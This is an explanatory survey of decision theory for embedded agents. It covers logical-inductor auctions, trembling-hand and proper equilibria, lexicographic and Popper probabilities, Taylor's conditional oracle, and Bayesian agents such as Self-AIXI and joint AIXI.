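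The agent does worse if the predictor cannot foresee its tests. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent receives the value of the bill it takes plus 100p, where p is the predicted probability that it takes the five. Suppose the hypotheses have access to p. One of them can then promise exactly 10 + 100p for taking the ten and keep its promise every time. By the theorem on guaranteed rewards, the agent must then take the ten in almost every round. Once the predictor has learned this, the agent earns about 10 per round, as it would with random exploration.

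Troll Bridge turns out differently because a proof that crossing leads to an explosion does not lower the bid of a hypothesis that promises 10 for crossing. This hypothesis can keep winning for as long as the bridge holds. The argument from Löb's theorem fails because it depends on the proof changing what the agent does. But the troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever a hypothesis wins with money from its allowance. A hypothesis normally needs that money for its first win, so the agent might never see a safe crossing.

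For games between two such agents, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem. In the long run, each player gets at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a fixed action whatever the other does. Conversely, for any outcome that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of these agents settles arbitrarily close to it. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, the agents can learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round.

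The proof builds both agents together. They usually cooperate, and each states an estimate of, say, 1.5. In occasional rounds, one player tests the hypotheses that promise more than this while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 then receives only 1, so its record falls, although it would have received 3 in an ordinary round. The coverage requirement allows such one-sided tests, and the promises don't prevent this result because the hypotheses cannot distinguish the test rounds from ordinary ones.

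In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, Oesterheld explains that exact copies learn to cooperate because whenever one defects, the other does too. If the agents differ, one can defect without the other defecting, for instance by letting some detail of the surroundings decide when to defect. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, but their hypotheses were simple and were not designed to coordinate.

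### What a test costs

People can check a forecaster's predictions without acting on them, by seeing whether they come true. Oesterheld contrasts this with advice to exercise more, which nobody can check without following it. In the auction, too, the agent can test a hypothesis only by following it, so it sometimes has to follow one with a terrible record.

Suppose the fourth hypothesis promises 1 for an action that in fact pays 0, while the best hypothesis bids 0.5. Each time the fourth hypothesis has saved slightly more than 0.5, it outbids the best one and loses all its savings. Under the example schedule this happens around rounds 1,700, 5 million and 15 billion, becoming very rare but never stopping.

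Rare tests also delay good hypotheses. If the thousandth hypothesis on the list needs 0.5 to win its first auction, it has to save for so many rounds that the number has more than 200,000 digits. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the theory's conditions and shortens the wait to about 62 billion rounds. But it raises the total allowance over the first million rounds from about 24 to about 3,300, which unreliable hypotheses can spend on bad actions. Oesterheld describes the speed of learning as a balance between funding the right hypothesis early and not funding too many wrong ones, but the paper's theorems don't bound how long learning takes.

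Like the usual logical-inductor setting, the theory scores each round separately and so ignores lasting harm. An agent whose action reduced all later rewards to 0 could still meet both requirements, since no option would then be worth more than 0. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent certain to become optimal in every computable environment eventually brings about every event that stays within its reach, unless the true environment offers near-perfect rewards forever. It therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they count as incapacitation. The standard of optimality doesn't prevent this, because an agent in a trap only has to do as well as it can from there. Their theorem concerns a stronger guarantee than the auction's, but both guarantees require the agent to keep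 trying things.

An easier check would compare the agent's results with the advice it did not follow. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies an observer who sees a decision-maker's choices, their results, and an adviser's recommendations. If both parties recommend what they think best, the observer cannot tell whether following the adviser would have produced better results. A scoring rule can identify the better-informed party if the two choose simultaneously and each wants only to win the comparison. But with two options, no such rule also guarantees more than half of the best achievable welfare, and choosing at random already guarantees half.

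An agent can avoid some dangerous tests by asking someone who knows the answer. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't safely ignore an untried action or try it. Their agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has met. If knowledge carries over between similar situations, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks fall to zero.

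### Hypotheses that recommend whole policies

The theory applies to policies if each option is a complete policy. In the example with the lamp and the two bills, a hypothesis can recommend "always ten" and promise 0.5. After one successful test, the hypothesis can afford to win every auction. The agent never has to value "five on red, ten on green", because no hypothesis can keep a promise of more than 0.375 for that policy.

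To test a policy, the agent has to adopt the whole policy, since others may respond to more than the action it leads to. Chance also makes single tests less informative. "Five on red, ten on green" pays $7.50 on average but either $5 or $10 in any one round. A hypothesis that promises $7.40 therefore gains only 10 cents per test on average, and its record may fall for a while.

The number of policies is still a problem if each one needs its own hypothesis. With about a million policies, the last hypothesis would need roughly 6 × 10²² rounds to accumulate 0.5, even with the faster allowance. But a hypothesis is a program, so a single one can compute the best policy from what the agent has learned about individual actions. The wait then depends on that program's place on the list, not on the number of policies. This does not help if a predictor rewards only a secret policy, because the agent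 has to find the one hypothesis that happens to name it.

When an agent acts repeatedly in a task that regularly restarts, Oesterheld suggests treating each episode as one decision. If the task never restarts, the winner of an auction could receive the later rewards in instalments, with later instalments discounted more, though he has not analysed this in detail. One difficulty is that a hypothesis with a plan for the next 100 steps cannot promise the plan's full value, because it has to expect a foolish hypothesis to win an auction partway through.

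Selling the whole plan as a single lot would prevent such interruptions, but it would also prevent anyone from stopping a bad plan. Letting others buy the plan partway through would lower the initial bids. Suppose a plan will pay 12 or 4 with equal chance, and everyone learns which before it ends. If a rival can force a sale by paying slightly more than the original price, it will do so only when the plan is going to pay 12. A hypothesis that paid 8 for the plan then gets back either about 8 or 4, which averages about 6. It therefore has to bid less than the plan is worth, and the agent may follow a worse plan instead.

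## Values defined as limits of vanishing mistakes

An agent that learns by testing policies has to keep taking bad options, however rarely. It could instead calculate the policies' values without actually exploring. To do this, it supposes that it adopts every policy with some small probability, computes the conditional expected utilities, and takes their limits as that probability shrinks to zero.

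Take the lamp and the two bills again, with an agent that is certain of adopting "always five". Replace the certainty with a probability ε for each of the other three policies. Then

V(always ten) = (10 × ε) ÷ ε = 10

for every positive ε, so the limit is 10, although the ratio at ε = 0 is still 0 ÷ 0. The slope of a curve in calculus is a limit of the same kind. The two mixed policies come out at 7.50, and the agent adopts "always ten". Its old certainty was therefore wrong, but if it starts from the certainty that it will adopt "always ten", the calculation gives the same values and confirms the belief.

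### Trembling hands

The method comes from game theory. In an equilibrium, each strategy only has to be a best response to what the other players actually do, so a player can make an absurd threat and lose nothing if the threat never has to be carried out. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, excluded such equilibria by supposing that players' hands might tremble, so that every strategy has some chance of being played by mistake.

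Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the incumbent can yield or fight. The entrant's payoff comes first.

| Entrant | Incumbent yields | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enters | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

"Stay out" and "fight" form an equilibrium. The entrant would get 0 by entering, and the incumbent gets 3 whether it plans to fight or yield, because the entrant stays out. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability ε, yielding is worth 3 − ε to the incumbent and fighting is worth 3 − 3ε, so the incumbent should yield for any ε > 0, however small.

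An equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if each player's strategy remains best against at least one sequence of mistakes in which every strategy has a positive probability and the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* explains that an equilibrium without this property cannot be a good prediction under any conceivable theory of improbable mistakes. But one such theory is enough to make an equilibrium perfect, even if the theory is strange.

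Lecture notes from KTH (2013), a university in Stockholm, illustrate this by giving the entrant a third option, shooting itself in the foot. The entrant then gets −4, and the incumbent gets 0 if it yields and 1 if it fights. Let a be the probability that the entrant enters by mistake and b the probability that it shoots itself in the foot. Fighting is better for the incumbent if b is more than 2a. Some sequences of mistakes satisfy this, so adding an option that no sensible entrant would take makes "stay out" and "fight" pass Selten's test.

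Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, responded with "proper" equilibrium, which requires that if one mistake lowers a player's payoff more than another, the probability of the worse mistake must become negligible compared with that of the other. Against an incumbent that fights, entering lowers the entrant's payoff by 1 and shooting itself in the foot lowers it by 5. So b must vanish faster than a, and the incumbent should yield. Myerson shows that proper equilibria always exist and are all perfect.

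It is less clear why mistakes should follow this rule. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, object that the usual story doesn't explain why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones, and try to derive the rule from the players' strategic choices. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, find that methods that delete inferior strategies in rounds rest on a similar hidden assumption, that a strategy deleted late is infinitely more likely than one deleted early. Splitting one round into two can change the final result.

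### Which mistakes vanish fastest

An agent that values policies in this way faces the same question. "Always ten" brings 10 if the agent adopts it through a deliberate change of mind and −90 if the damaging hardware fault is the cause, so its value depends only on the relative probability of the two causes. As both probabilities go to zero, the limit depends on what happens to their ratio. In the table, the rarer cause's probability is the square of the more common cause's, except in the last row, where the two probabilities are equal.

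| What vanishes faster | Commoner cause at 0.1 | at 0.01 | at 0.001 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Deliberate changes | −80.9 | −89.0 | −89.9 | −90 |
| Neither | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

If the probabilities of the two causes shrink at other rates, the limit can be anywhere between −90 and 10. If their ratio keeps oscillating as they shrink, there is no limit.

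In the plain problem, any reasonable way of adding a little randomness and then removing it gives the same answer, because the ten pays 10 whatever made the agent take it. When the payoff depends on why the agent acted, the answer can depend on the choice of noise. Myerson's rule does not settle which noise to use, because it ranks options by how much the agent would lose by taking them, and here choice and fault lead to the same option. A designer could list "ten by choice" and "ten by fault" as separate options, in which case the rule would make faults negligible and give 10. But the designer would first have to know about the two causes and what each one pays.

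Daniel Kokotajlo describes a more ordinary case in a comment on *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (Demski, 2017). Someone may well forgive a defection that was only a random experiment, so defecting seems harmless, much as stealing did to the exploring security guard. Making the experiments ever rarer eliminates the losses from exploration in the limit, but the bias remains because every defection in the calculation is still an accident.

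### Ranked beliefs

An agent can have a ranked list of probability distributions instead of sequences of shrinking probabilities. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) calls such a list a lexicographic probability system. The first distribution is the agent's main theory of what will happen, the second is its fallback, and so on. The agent compares two acts by their expected utility under the first distribution. If they tie, it moves down the list until a distribution separates them, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second.

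To find a probability given some event, the agent goes down the list to the first distribution that gives the event a positive probability, and applies the ratio formula there. For the two bills, the list might be:

1. The agent adopts "always five".
2. The agent adopts "always ten" through a deliberate change.
3. The agent adopts "always ten" through a fault.

The top theory gives "always ten" probability 0, so the agent uses the next theory and gets a value of 10. If the last two theories swap places, the value is −90. If a single theory gives both causes an even chance, the value is −40. These are the three limits from the table.

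Blume and colleagues prove that in finite problems, ranked lists of beliefs and sequences of vanishing mistakes are interchangeable. In two-player games, an equilibrium is perfect if and only if it is consistent with beliefs that give every possible action positive probability somewhere on the list. It is proper if those beliefs can also treat each action as infinitely more likely than any action the other player likes less.

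They illustrate the difference with a symmetric game, in which both players choose low, middle or high. The table shows what a player receives.

| Own choice | Other plays low | Other plays middle | Other plays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If both players are expected to play middle, then middle and high are each worth 2 before mistakes are considered. Middle is better if the other player is more likely to play low by mistake than high, and high is better if the reverse is true. Both playing middle is therefore a perfect equilibrium. It is not proper, because a player loses 1 by slipping to low and nothing by slipping to high. The only proper equilibrium is for both to play high, which also gives them the highest payoff.

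### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek's proposal to take conditional probability as basic has precise versions that go back to Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives what are essentially Rényi's axioms. There is a collection of events that the agent may condition on, which excludes the impossible event. For any A and B in the collection, and any events C and D:

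1. P(A | A) = 1.
2. P(C or D | A) = P(C | A) + P(D | A) if C and D cannot both happen.
3. P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) if C implies B and B implies A.

Popper's version lets the agent condition on any statement whatever. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, list four axioms:

1. P(a | a) = 1.
2. The probabilities given a obey the ordinary laws for finitely many alternatives, unless P(not a | a) = 1.
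3. P(a and b | c) = P(a | c) × P(b | a and c).
4. If P(a | b) and P(b | a) are both 1, then a and b give every statement the same probability.

The exception in the second axiom is for contradictions. Every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction. The unconditional probability of a statement is its probability given something trivially true. The agent can condition on a statement even when its unconditional probability is zero, without dividing by zero.

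The axioms barely constrain what replaces it. The policy "always ten" has probability 0, so the product rule again requires only that 0 × x = 0, where x is the probability of a payoff of 10 given that policy, and this holds for every x. If the payoff is otherwise −90, the policy's value is 100x − 90, which can be anything from −90 to 10.

The axioms relate such values to one another. Let N be the event that the agent adopts some policy other than "always five". N also has probability 0. Suppose that, given N, a deliberate "always ten" has probability 0.2 and a faulty one 0.3. Then 40% of the cases of "always ten" are deliberate, and its value must be 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 90 = −50, but the agent was just as free to choose the 0.2 and the 0.3.

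In a finite setting, this freedom is a choice of how to rank mistakes. Halpern proves that Popper's conditional probability functions then correspond one to one with ranked lists whose theories do not overlap. Brickhill and Horsten consider the worry that these functions could be arbitrary, and prove that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to a probability function that gives each possible event a positive, possibly infinitesimal, value. This result is a good reason to accept Popper functions as probabilities, but it does not help an agent choose among them.

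With infinitely many policies, a Popper function can treat them all alike, which exploration cannot do. Halpern describes an example, essentially due to Robert Stalnaker, that uses the whole numbers. If the numbers stand for policies, each policy has probability 0, but given any finite group of them, every member is equally likely. No ranked list of distributions can match this, because some distribution in the list would have to give infinitely many policies the same positive probability.

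### Taylor's conditional oracle

A limit requires a sequence, and so far the designer has had to supply it. Jessica Taylor's 2018 post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* builds the sequence into the definition of the agent's beliefs. The agent consults an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities, including ones about the agent itself. The definitions assume a finite set of programs that may use randomness and consult the device, and that always stop and return 0 or 1.

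- A conditional oracle is a function that takes four programs m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂ and answers 0 or 1. An answer of 1 is meant to say that "m₁ returns 1, given that n₁ does" is more probable than "m₂ returns 1, given that n₂ does".
- An oracle distribution Q gives a probability to each possible oracle. It is fully mixed if all these probabilities are positive.
- Q weakly leads to Q′ if oracles drawn from Q′ answer correctly about what the programs do when they use oracles drawn from Q.
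- Q leads to Q′ if the pair is a limit of pairs in which a fully mixed distribution weakly leads to another distribution. Q also leads to any mixture of the distributions it reaches in this way.
- Q is reflective if it leads to itself.

To define a correct answer without dividing, compare two products, writing m₁ for "m₁ returns 1" and so on:

P(m₁ and n₁) × P(n₂) and P(m₂ and n₂) × P(n₁).

The answer must be 1 if the left product is larger and 0 if the right one is larger. Dividing both products by P(n₁) × P(n₂) gives the two conditional probabilities. If either condition has probability zero, both products are 0 and any answer counts as correct. "Weakly leads to" therefore allows spurious values, which the limit is meant to exclude.

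Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria. The two kinds of leading are the same for fully mixed distributions, but in general the one defined by limits is stricter.

In the five-and-ten problem, the world returns 1 if the agent takes the ten and 0 if it takes the five. The agent asks the oracle whether a result of 1 is more likely given that it takes the ten or given that it takes the five, and acts on the answer. The theorem is that under any reflective distribution, the agent takes the ten with probability 1:

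1. If Q is reflective, it is a limit, or a mixture of limits, of distributions Q′₁, Q′₂ and so on. Each of these answers correctly about a fully mixed distribution Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and these approach Q.
2. Some oracles make the agent take the ten and others make it take the five. Under a fully mixed distribution, both actions therefore have positive probability.
3. The chance of a 1 is then exactly 1 given the ten and 0 given the five.
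4. So every Q′ on the list must favour the ten with certainty.
5. The same is then true of any limit of these distributions and of any mixture of such limits, including Q.

If the oracle instead always favours the five, the agent always takes the five and both products are 0. The oracle's answer then counts as correct, so this outcome is consistent. But if the probability of taking the ten is one in a million, the products become 0.000001 × 0.999999 and 0, and the only correct answer is the ten. Every fully mixed distribution near "always five" leads to "always ten", which is why Taylor calls the bad equilibrium extremely unstable. "Always ten" passes the test because the distributions near it lead back to it. As a commenter put it, a correct oracle is not enough, and the oracle that passes the test is also "a limit of black boxes that are slightly wrong".

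### Errors that come together

The proof works only if the ten pays the same whichever error makes the agent take it. Like Selten's test, the definition requires only that some sequence of errors works. It also allows errors in different answers to coincide, so the fault can return if the payoff varies. Suppose the ten pays −90 whenever the oracle also gets an unrelated, easy question wrong. If nearly all errors towards the ten come with that second error, the agent takes the five, and "always five" is reflective.

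Taylor found a case that needs no such contrivance. To choose among three actions, the agent splits into two parts, each with a yes-or-no decision. The post proves that this works for one problem with three bills, but it can fail if the actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The first part takes the 0 or passes control to the second part, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the agent settles on 0.5, and the first part takes the 0 in three quarters of the rare cases where the second part would choose 1. Choosing 1 then seems to be worth only 0.25, so the second part chooses 0.5. The first part correctly passes control, since 0.5 is better than 0. The agent stays at 0.5 because of its own threat to take the 0 when it would otherwise choose 1, even though it carries out that threat with probability 0.

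Taylor considers this a serious problem for agents that make several decisions in a row and for groups that share a goal. It also affects a policy selector built from two-way choices, which would need 1,048,575 of them for 1,048,576 policies. As a fix, Taylor suggests an oracle with more than two possible answers, so that the agent could pick an action or a whole policy in one query. This would remove the split within the agent, but other programs could still err at the same time as the agent.

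Such coincidences can determine whether two players who consult the same oracle cooperate. Suppose both expect to defect in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other). If the other player nearly always defects when one cooperates by mistake, cooperating is worth about 0, and they go on defecting. If the other nearly always makes the same mistake, cooperating is worth about 2, and mutual defection is unstable. Mutual cooperation is stable if mistaken defections nearly always happen together. For players with different programs, the definition permits both separate and joint mistakes, so it does not determine which outcome they reach.

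The construction also requires a finite set of programs and an oracle that no one could build. Taylor left open how to combine the construction with logical inductors and whether a version of Troll Bridge would defeat it.

### What the agent must already know

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, Demski welcomes the conditional oracle as support for the view that values given zero-probability events should be limits. Popper's axioms already implied something similar, and Taylor contributed a particular way to construct the limits. Demski describes Taylor's agent as learning from an infinite sequence of other agents that explore less and less. Taylor replied in a comment that those agents may behave very oddly, because the rationality requirement allows them to do insane things with very small probability. The values of untaken options come from those rare cases.

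Kokotajlo had suggested that taking conditional probability as basic might solve the problem of accidental defections. Demski answered that it helps somewhat, but that an agent gets good values this way only if it already knows enough about the structure of its situation. In the case of the two bills, the agent would need to know that the ten pays 10 in every possible history. Every Popper function and every sequence of mistakes then gives the right value. If the agent also considers histories in which the ten brings −90, it needs some other reason to rank them last. Demski sees proof-searching agents similarly, as resembling the limit of an agent that explores only in non-standard models. They too succeed when they can derive the structure by logic, but an agent that has to learn the structure must sometimes actually explore.

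In Demski's Scary Door problem, an agent thinks that red doors of a certain shade may conceal monsters that would destroy the universe if disturbed. Only opening one would settle the matter, and if the doors were safe, opening them would sometimes be useful. The conditional oracle gives the agent a definite value for opening a door, but this value only reflects what the agent already believed about monsters. Correcting it would require actually opening a door, which risks permanent disaster. Demski concludes that five-and-ten is different because reasoning alone can solve it.

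## Bayesian agents whose beliefs never reach zero

Taking a limit gives a value where an agent's beliefs contain a zero, but a designer could also choose beliefs that contain no zeros. Beliefs have "full support" if they give every possible history a positive probability, and the ratio formula is then always defined. Meulemans and colleagues use such beliefs for their self-predicting agents.

### Beliefs about whole universes

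An "embedded Bayesian agent" has hypotheses called "universes". Each universe λ is a rule that generates a complete history, including the agent's actions. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, and e the next observation, which includes the reward. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ | h), and ρ is the weighted average of the universes' predictions.

When the agent considers an action, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in:

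w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h).

It predicts the next observation with these new weights, summing over all universes:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a).

After the agent acts and sees e, it multiplies the weight of each universe λ by λ(e | h, a) and divides by ρ(e | h, a). It uses the predictions of ρ to choose the action with the highest expected long-run reward. This is the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, applied to beliefs about universes. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

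The first formula divides by ρ(a | h), so it is undefined for any action that the agent is certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ must give positive probability to every finite history and to every action that could follow it. The agent looks for the best of all possible policies, including those that take actions ρ might otherwise rule out, and the best policy would be undefined if the value of some policies were undefined. They add that the condition is easy to meet, since it is enough to include one uniformly random universe among the hypotheses. In that universe all actions and observations are equally likely at every step, so every finite history is possible.

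### An agent that keeps the six

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that give rewards of 6 and 10, and the possible rewards are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. It starts with two hypotheses. In the "habit" universe, which has a weight of 0.99, the agent always takes the first action and receives 6. In the random universe, which has a weight of 0.01, the agent chooses either action with equal probability and every possible reward is equally likely, so the average reward is 5.

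The agent's probability of taking the ten is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Conditioning on taking the ten gives the random universe a weight of (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ 0.005 = 1.

| | Before choosing | Given the six | Given the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the habit universe | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Weight of the random universe | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 5.995 | 5 |

The agent takes the six. It no longer divides by zero, but its estimate of 5 for the ten is just the average of all possible rewards. The estimate would be the same if the ten's actual reward were 0. If the possible rewards ran from 0 to 14, the average would be 7, and the agent would take the ten, again regardless of the ten's actual reward.

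The initial weight of the random universe cancels, as the probability of the hardware fault did, so the ten would still be worth 5 if that weight were one in a trillion. Experience doesn't change the value either. A round in which the agent takes the six and receives 6 is 22 times as likely in the habit universe as in the random one, so after five such rounds the random universe has a weight of about two in a billion, but the ten is still worth 5. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because the agent expects that if it took the ten, it would be in a universe where rewards average 5 forever and there is nothing to learn.

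### Hypotheses that connect the two actions

The agent does better if its beliefs include a universe in which it sometimes takes the ten and the ten pays 10. Let the agent toss a coin in this "face value" universe too, and let each action pay what it really pays. If the face value universe has weight k and the random universe has weight r, the value of the ten is

(10k + 5r) ÷ (k + r),

which is more than 6 if k is more than a quarter of r. The agent can reach this ratio without ever taking the ten. Each six that pays 6 is 11 times as likely in the face value universe as in the random one. Even if k starts at a millionth of r, six such rounds raise it above r, and the agent takes the ten.

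This works because the random universe predicts the sixes badly. A universe that predicts them well is harder to discount. Suppose there is also a "trap" universe where the agent tosses a coin and the six pays 6, but everything pays 0 forever once the agent has taken the ten. This universe and the face value universe predict every six equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same while the agent keeps taking the six. If the trap universe starts with twice the weight, the ten eventually seems to be worth about 10 × 1/3 = 3.3, so the agent never takes it.

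A patient agent would still try the ten if it risked only one bad round, because what it learned could help it in every later round. Meulemans and colleagues say that Bayesian agents with broad beliefs explore this way, but that this is often not enough to overcome "dogmatic beliefs", such as the belief that any departure from the current policy leads to catastrophe. They think embedded agents may be especially vulnerable to such beliefs. An ordinary agent's dogmatic belief is about a danger in its environment, but an embedded agent can also take the mere fact that it departed from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

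The same sensitivity to its own actions can help an embedded agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents who repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each sees the other's moves and cares only about the current round. Each starts out believing with probability α that they are identical, and with probability 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

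Suppose both agents have defected for k rounds. Let α be the prior probability that they are identical, and m the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects that long against a defector. This history has probability m if the agents are identical, because only one policy has to fit it, and m² if they are independent, because two do. The odds that they are identical are therefore α to (1 − α) × m. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff once they are more likely than not to be identical.

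With α = 0.2, the agents start cooperating when m drops below 0.25. They come to prefer cooperation before either has tried it. But if at least a quarter of the pool, by prior weight, would go on defecting forever, m never drops below that threshold and both agents always defect.

### What convergence leaves open

The main convergence theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that, for some fixed positive number C, ρ gives every history at least C times its true probability. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

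The agent that keeps the six satisfies this condition. The true history is an endless run of sixes that each yield 6, and ρ gives every initial part of it a probability of at least 0.99. The agent's predictions are nearly right from the start and keep improving. But the theorem concerns what happens with positive probability in the true universe, which includes the agent's actual policy. The agent never takes the ten there, so its beliefs can contain a grain of truth even if every hypothesis is wrong about the ten.

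Meulemans and colleagues also prove that groups of such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match the true probabilities of the histories that the agents' policies produce. In the approximate version, no event's probability may be off by more than a small number ε. Always taking the six meets both conditions from the first round with ε = 0.01, although it gives up 4 per round.

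In the exact version, an agent with a deterministic policy is certain of its own actions, so it again gives zero probability to every other action. This leaves its beliefs about what would follow those other actions undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them as limits of beliefs that have full support, much as game theorists use mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. They prove that when agents have to learn their rewards, as in the example with the six and the ten, then for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs of this kind make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions alone therefore do not rule out any deterministic policy in this setting, however bad.

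A stricter notion, the "embedded equilibrium", requires all agents to assign the same probabilities to the consequences of untaken actions. These probabilities come from a distribution over universes that someone outside the game supplies. In repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves, agents that share the same beliefs eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate embedded equilibrium. These agents agree about what untaken actions would lead to, but they may all be wrong.

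Active exploration can give a stronger guarantee. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers agents that model their environment but not themselves, and that choose actions by Thompson sampling, which means acting on randomly drawn hypotheses. The randomness makes them explore enough to learn every environment in their class. When all the agents use Thompson sampling, they approach a Nash equilibrium, not just a subjective one.

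Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting this method to embedded agents for future work, and note that such exploration can be unsafe. In the example with the trap, the agent would also soon stop exploring as it grew more confident in its own habit. The habit universe predicts each six with certainty and the face value universe predicts it with probability one half, so the weight of the face value universe roughly halves with every six. If that weight starts at 1%, the agent's chances of drawing the face value universe on successive rounds are about 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to only about 2%.

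### Keeping the self and the environment apart

Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, is a variant of Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI also has beliefs about its own policy, which it uses to predict its actions. Its actions change only these beliefs, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment.

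Suppose Self-AIXI is 99% confident that it always takes the six and assigns the remaining 1% to tossing a coin. Separately, it is 99% confident that both actions yield their face value and assigns the remaining 1% to random rewards. Conditioning on taking the ten makes it certain that it tosses a coin but doesn't change its beliefs about the rewards. The ten is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95, so the agent takes it. This depends on its hypotheses about the environment specifying what the ten yields. If its main hypothesis were that the ten yields nothing, Self-AIXI would keep taking the six, which would never correct the mistake.

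The separation has a drawback. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent whose initial beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent behaves just like an agent outside its environment. Such an agent can't take its own cooperation as evidence that a copy will cooperate. It might still learn to cooperate, but only by coming to believe something false, for instance that its environment copies its moves.

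Self-AIXI also plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. If a reward requires two unusual actions in a row, an agent that predicts it will not take the second has no reason to take the first. Its designers proved that Self-AIXI would eventually act like AIXI, which plans without limit, if a further condition holds. They conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a measure of simplicity for which the agent never learns to act on the best plan, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

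### Joint AIXI

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to embed AIXI. The resulting agent, "joint AIXI", applies AIXI's preference for simple programs to the whole history, including actions. It conditions on its own actions as an embedded Bayesian agent does, and it gives every finite history a positive probability.

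However, joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth, meaning that the true universe is not among its hypotheses, because its own behaviour is harder to compute than anything they can generate. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about how the actions arise and consider the worst case.

They prove that prediction can fail even in a very simple environment, where each observation copies the preceding action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct observation infinitely often falls below a fixed number less than 1. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. One difference is that joint AIXI weights its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, which affects its predictions of the observations.

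Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. A "normalised" version, which rescales them to add up to 1, predicts better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, this version's probability for the correct next observation approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. It follows that in the copying environment, the original version gives the missing probability to the possibility that the history ends, and does not keep expecting the wrong observation. The agent counts such an ending as a reward of 0 when it values its actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result for the normalised version probably doesn't extend to environments with chance events, but they leave the question open.

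They also point out that the failure requires an adversary to choose the actions. The agent itself may never produce such a sequence of actions, so they do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

The positive result guarantees no more about untaken actions than the earlier convergence theorem does. It covers the prediction that follows each action the agent takes, so if the agent takes the six in every round, none of these predictions is about the ten. The value the agent assigns to the ten in round 1,000 depends on the simplest programs that generate 999 sixes and then a ten, and those programs need not contain a sensible explanation of why the agent switched.

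Meulemans and colleagues restore the grain of truth with imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device. One is the "reflective oracle", which predates Taylor's conditional oracle and is related to it. With it, the agent's hypotheses can include universes that contain the agent itself, so the convergence theorem applies again, though it still guarantees nothing about actions the agent doesn't take.

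### From single actions to policies

All these agents condition on one action at a time. Policy-evidential theory instead conditions on everything the agent would do later. Meulemans and colleagues set it aside because they find it hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to current prediction models. A commenter in a forum discussion describes the work of Meulemans and colleagues as a mathematically rigorous evidential theory for embedded agents, but an "updateful" one, and so not very close to updateless decision theory.

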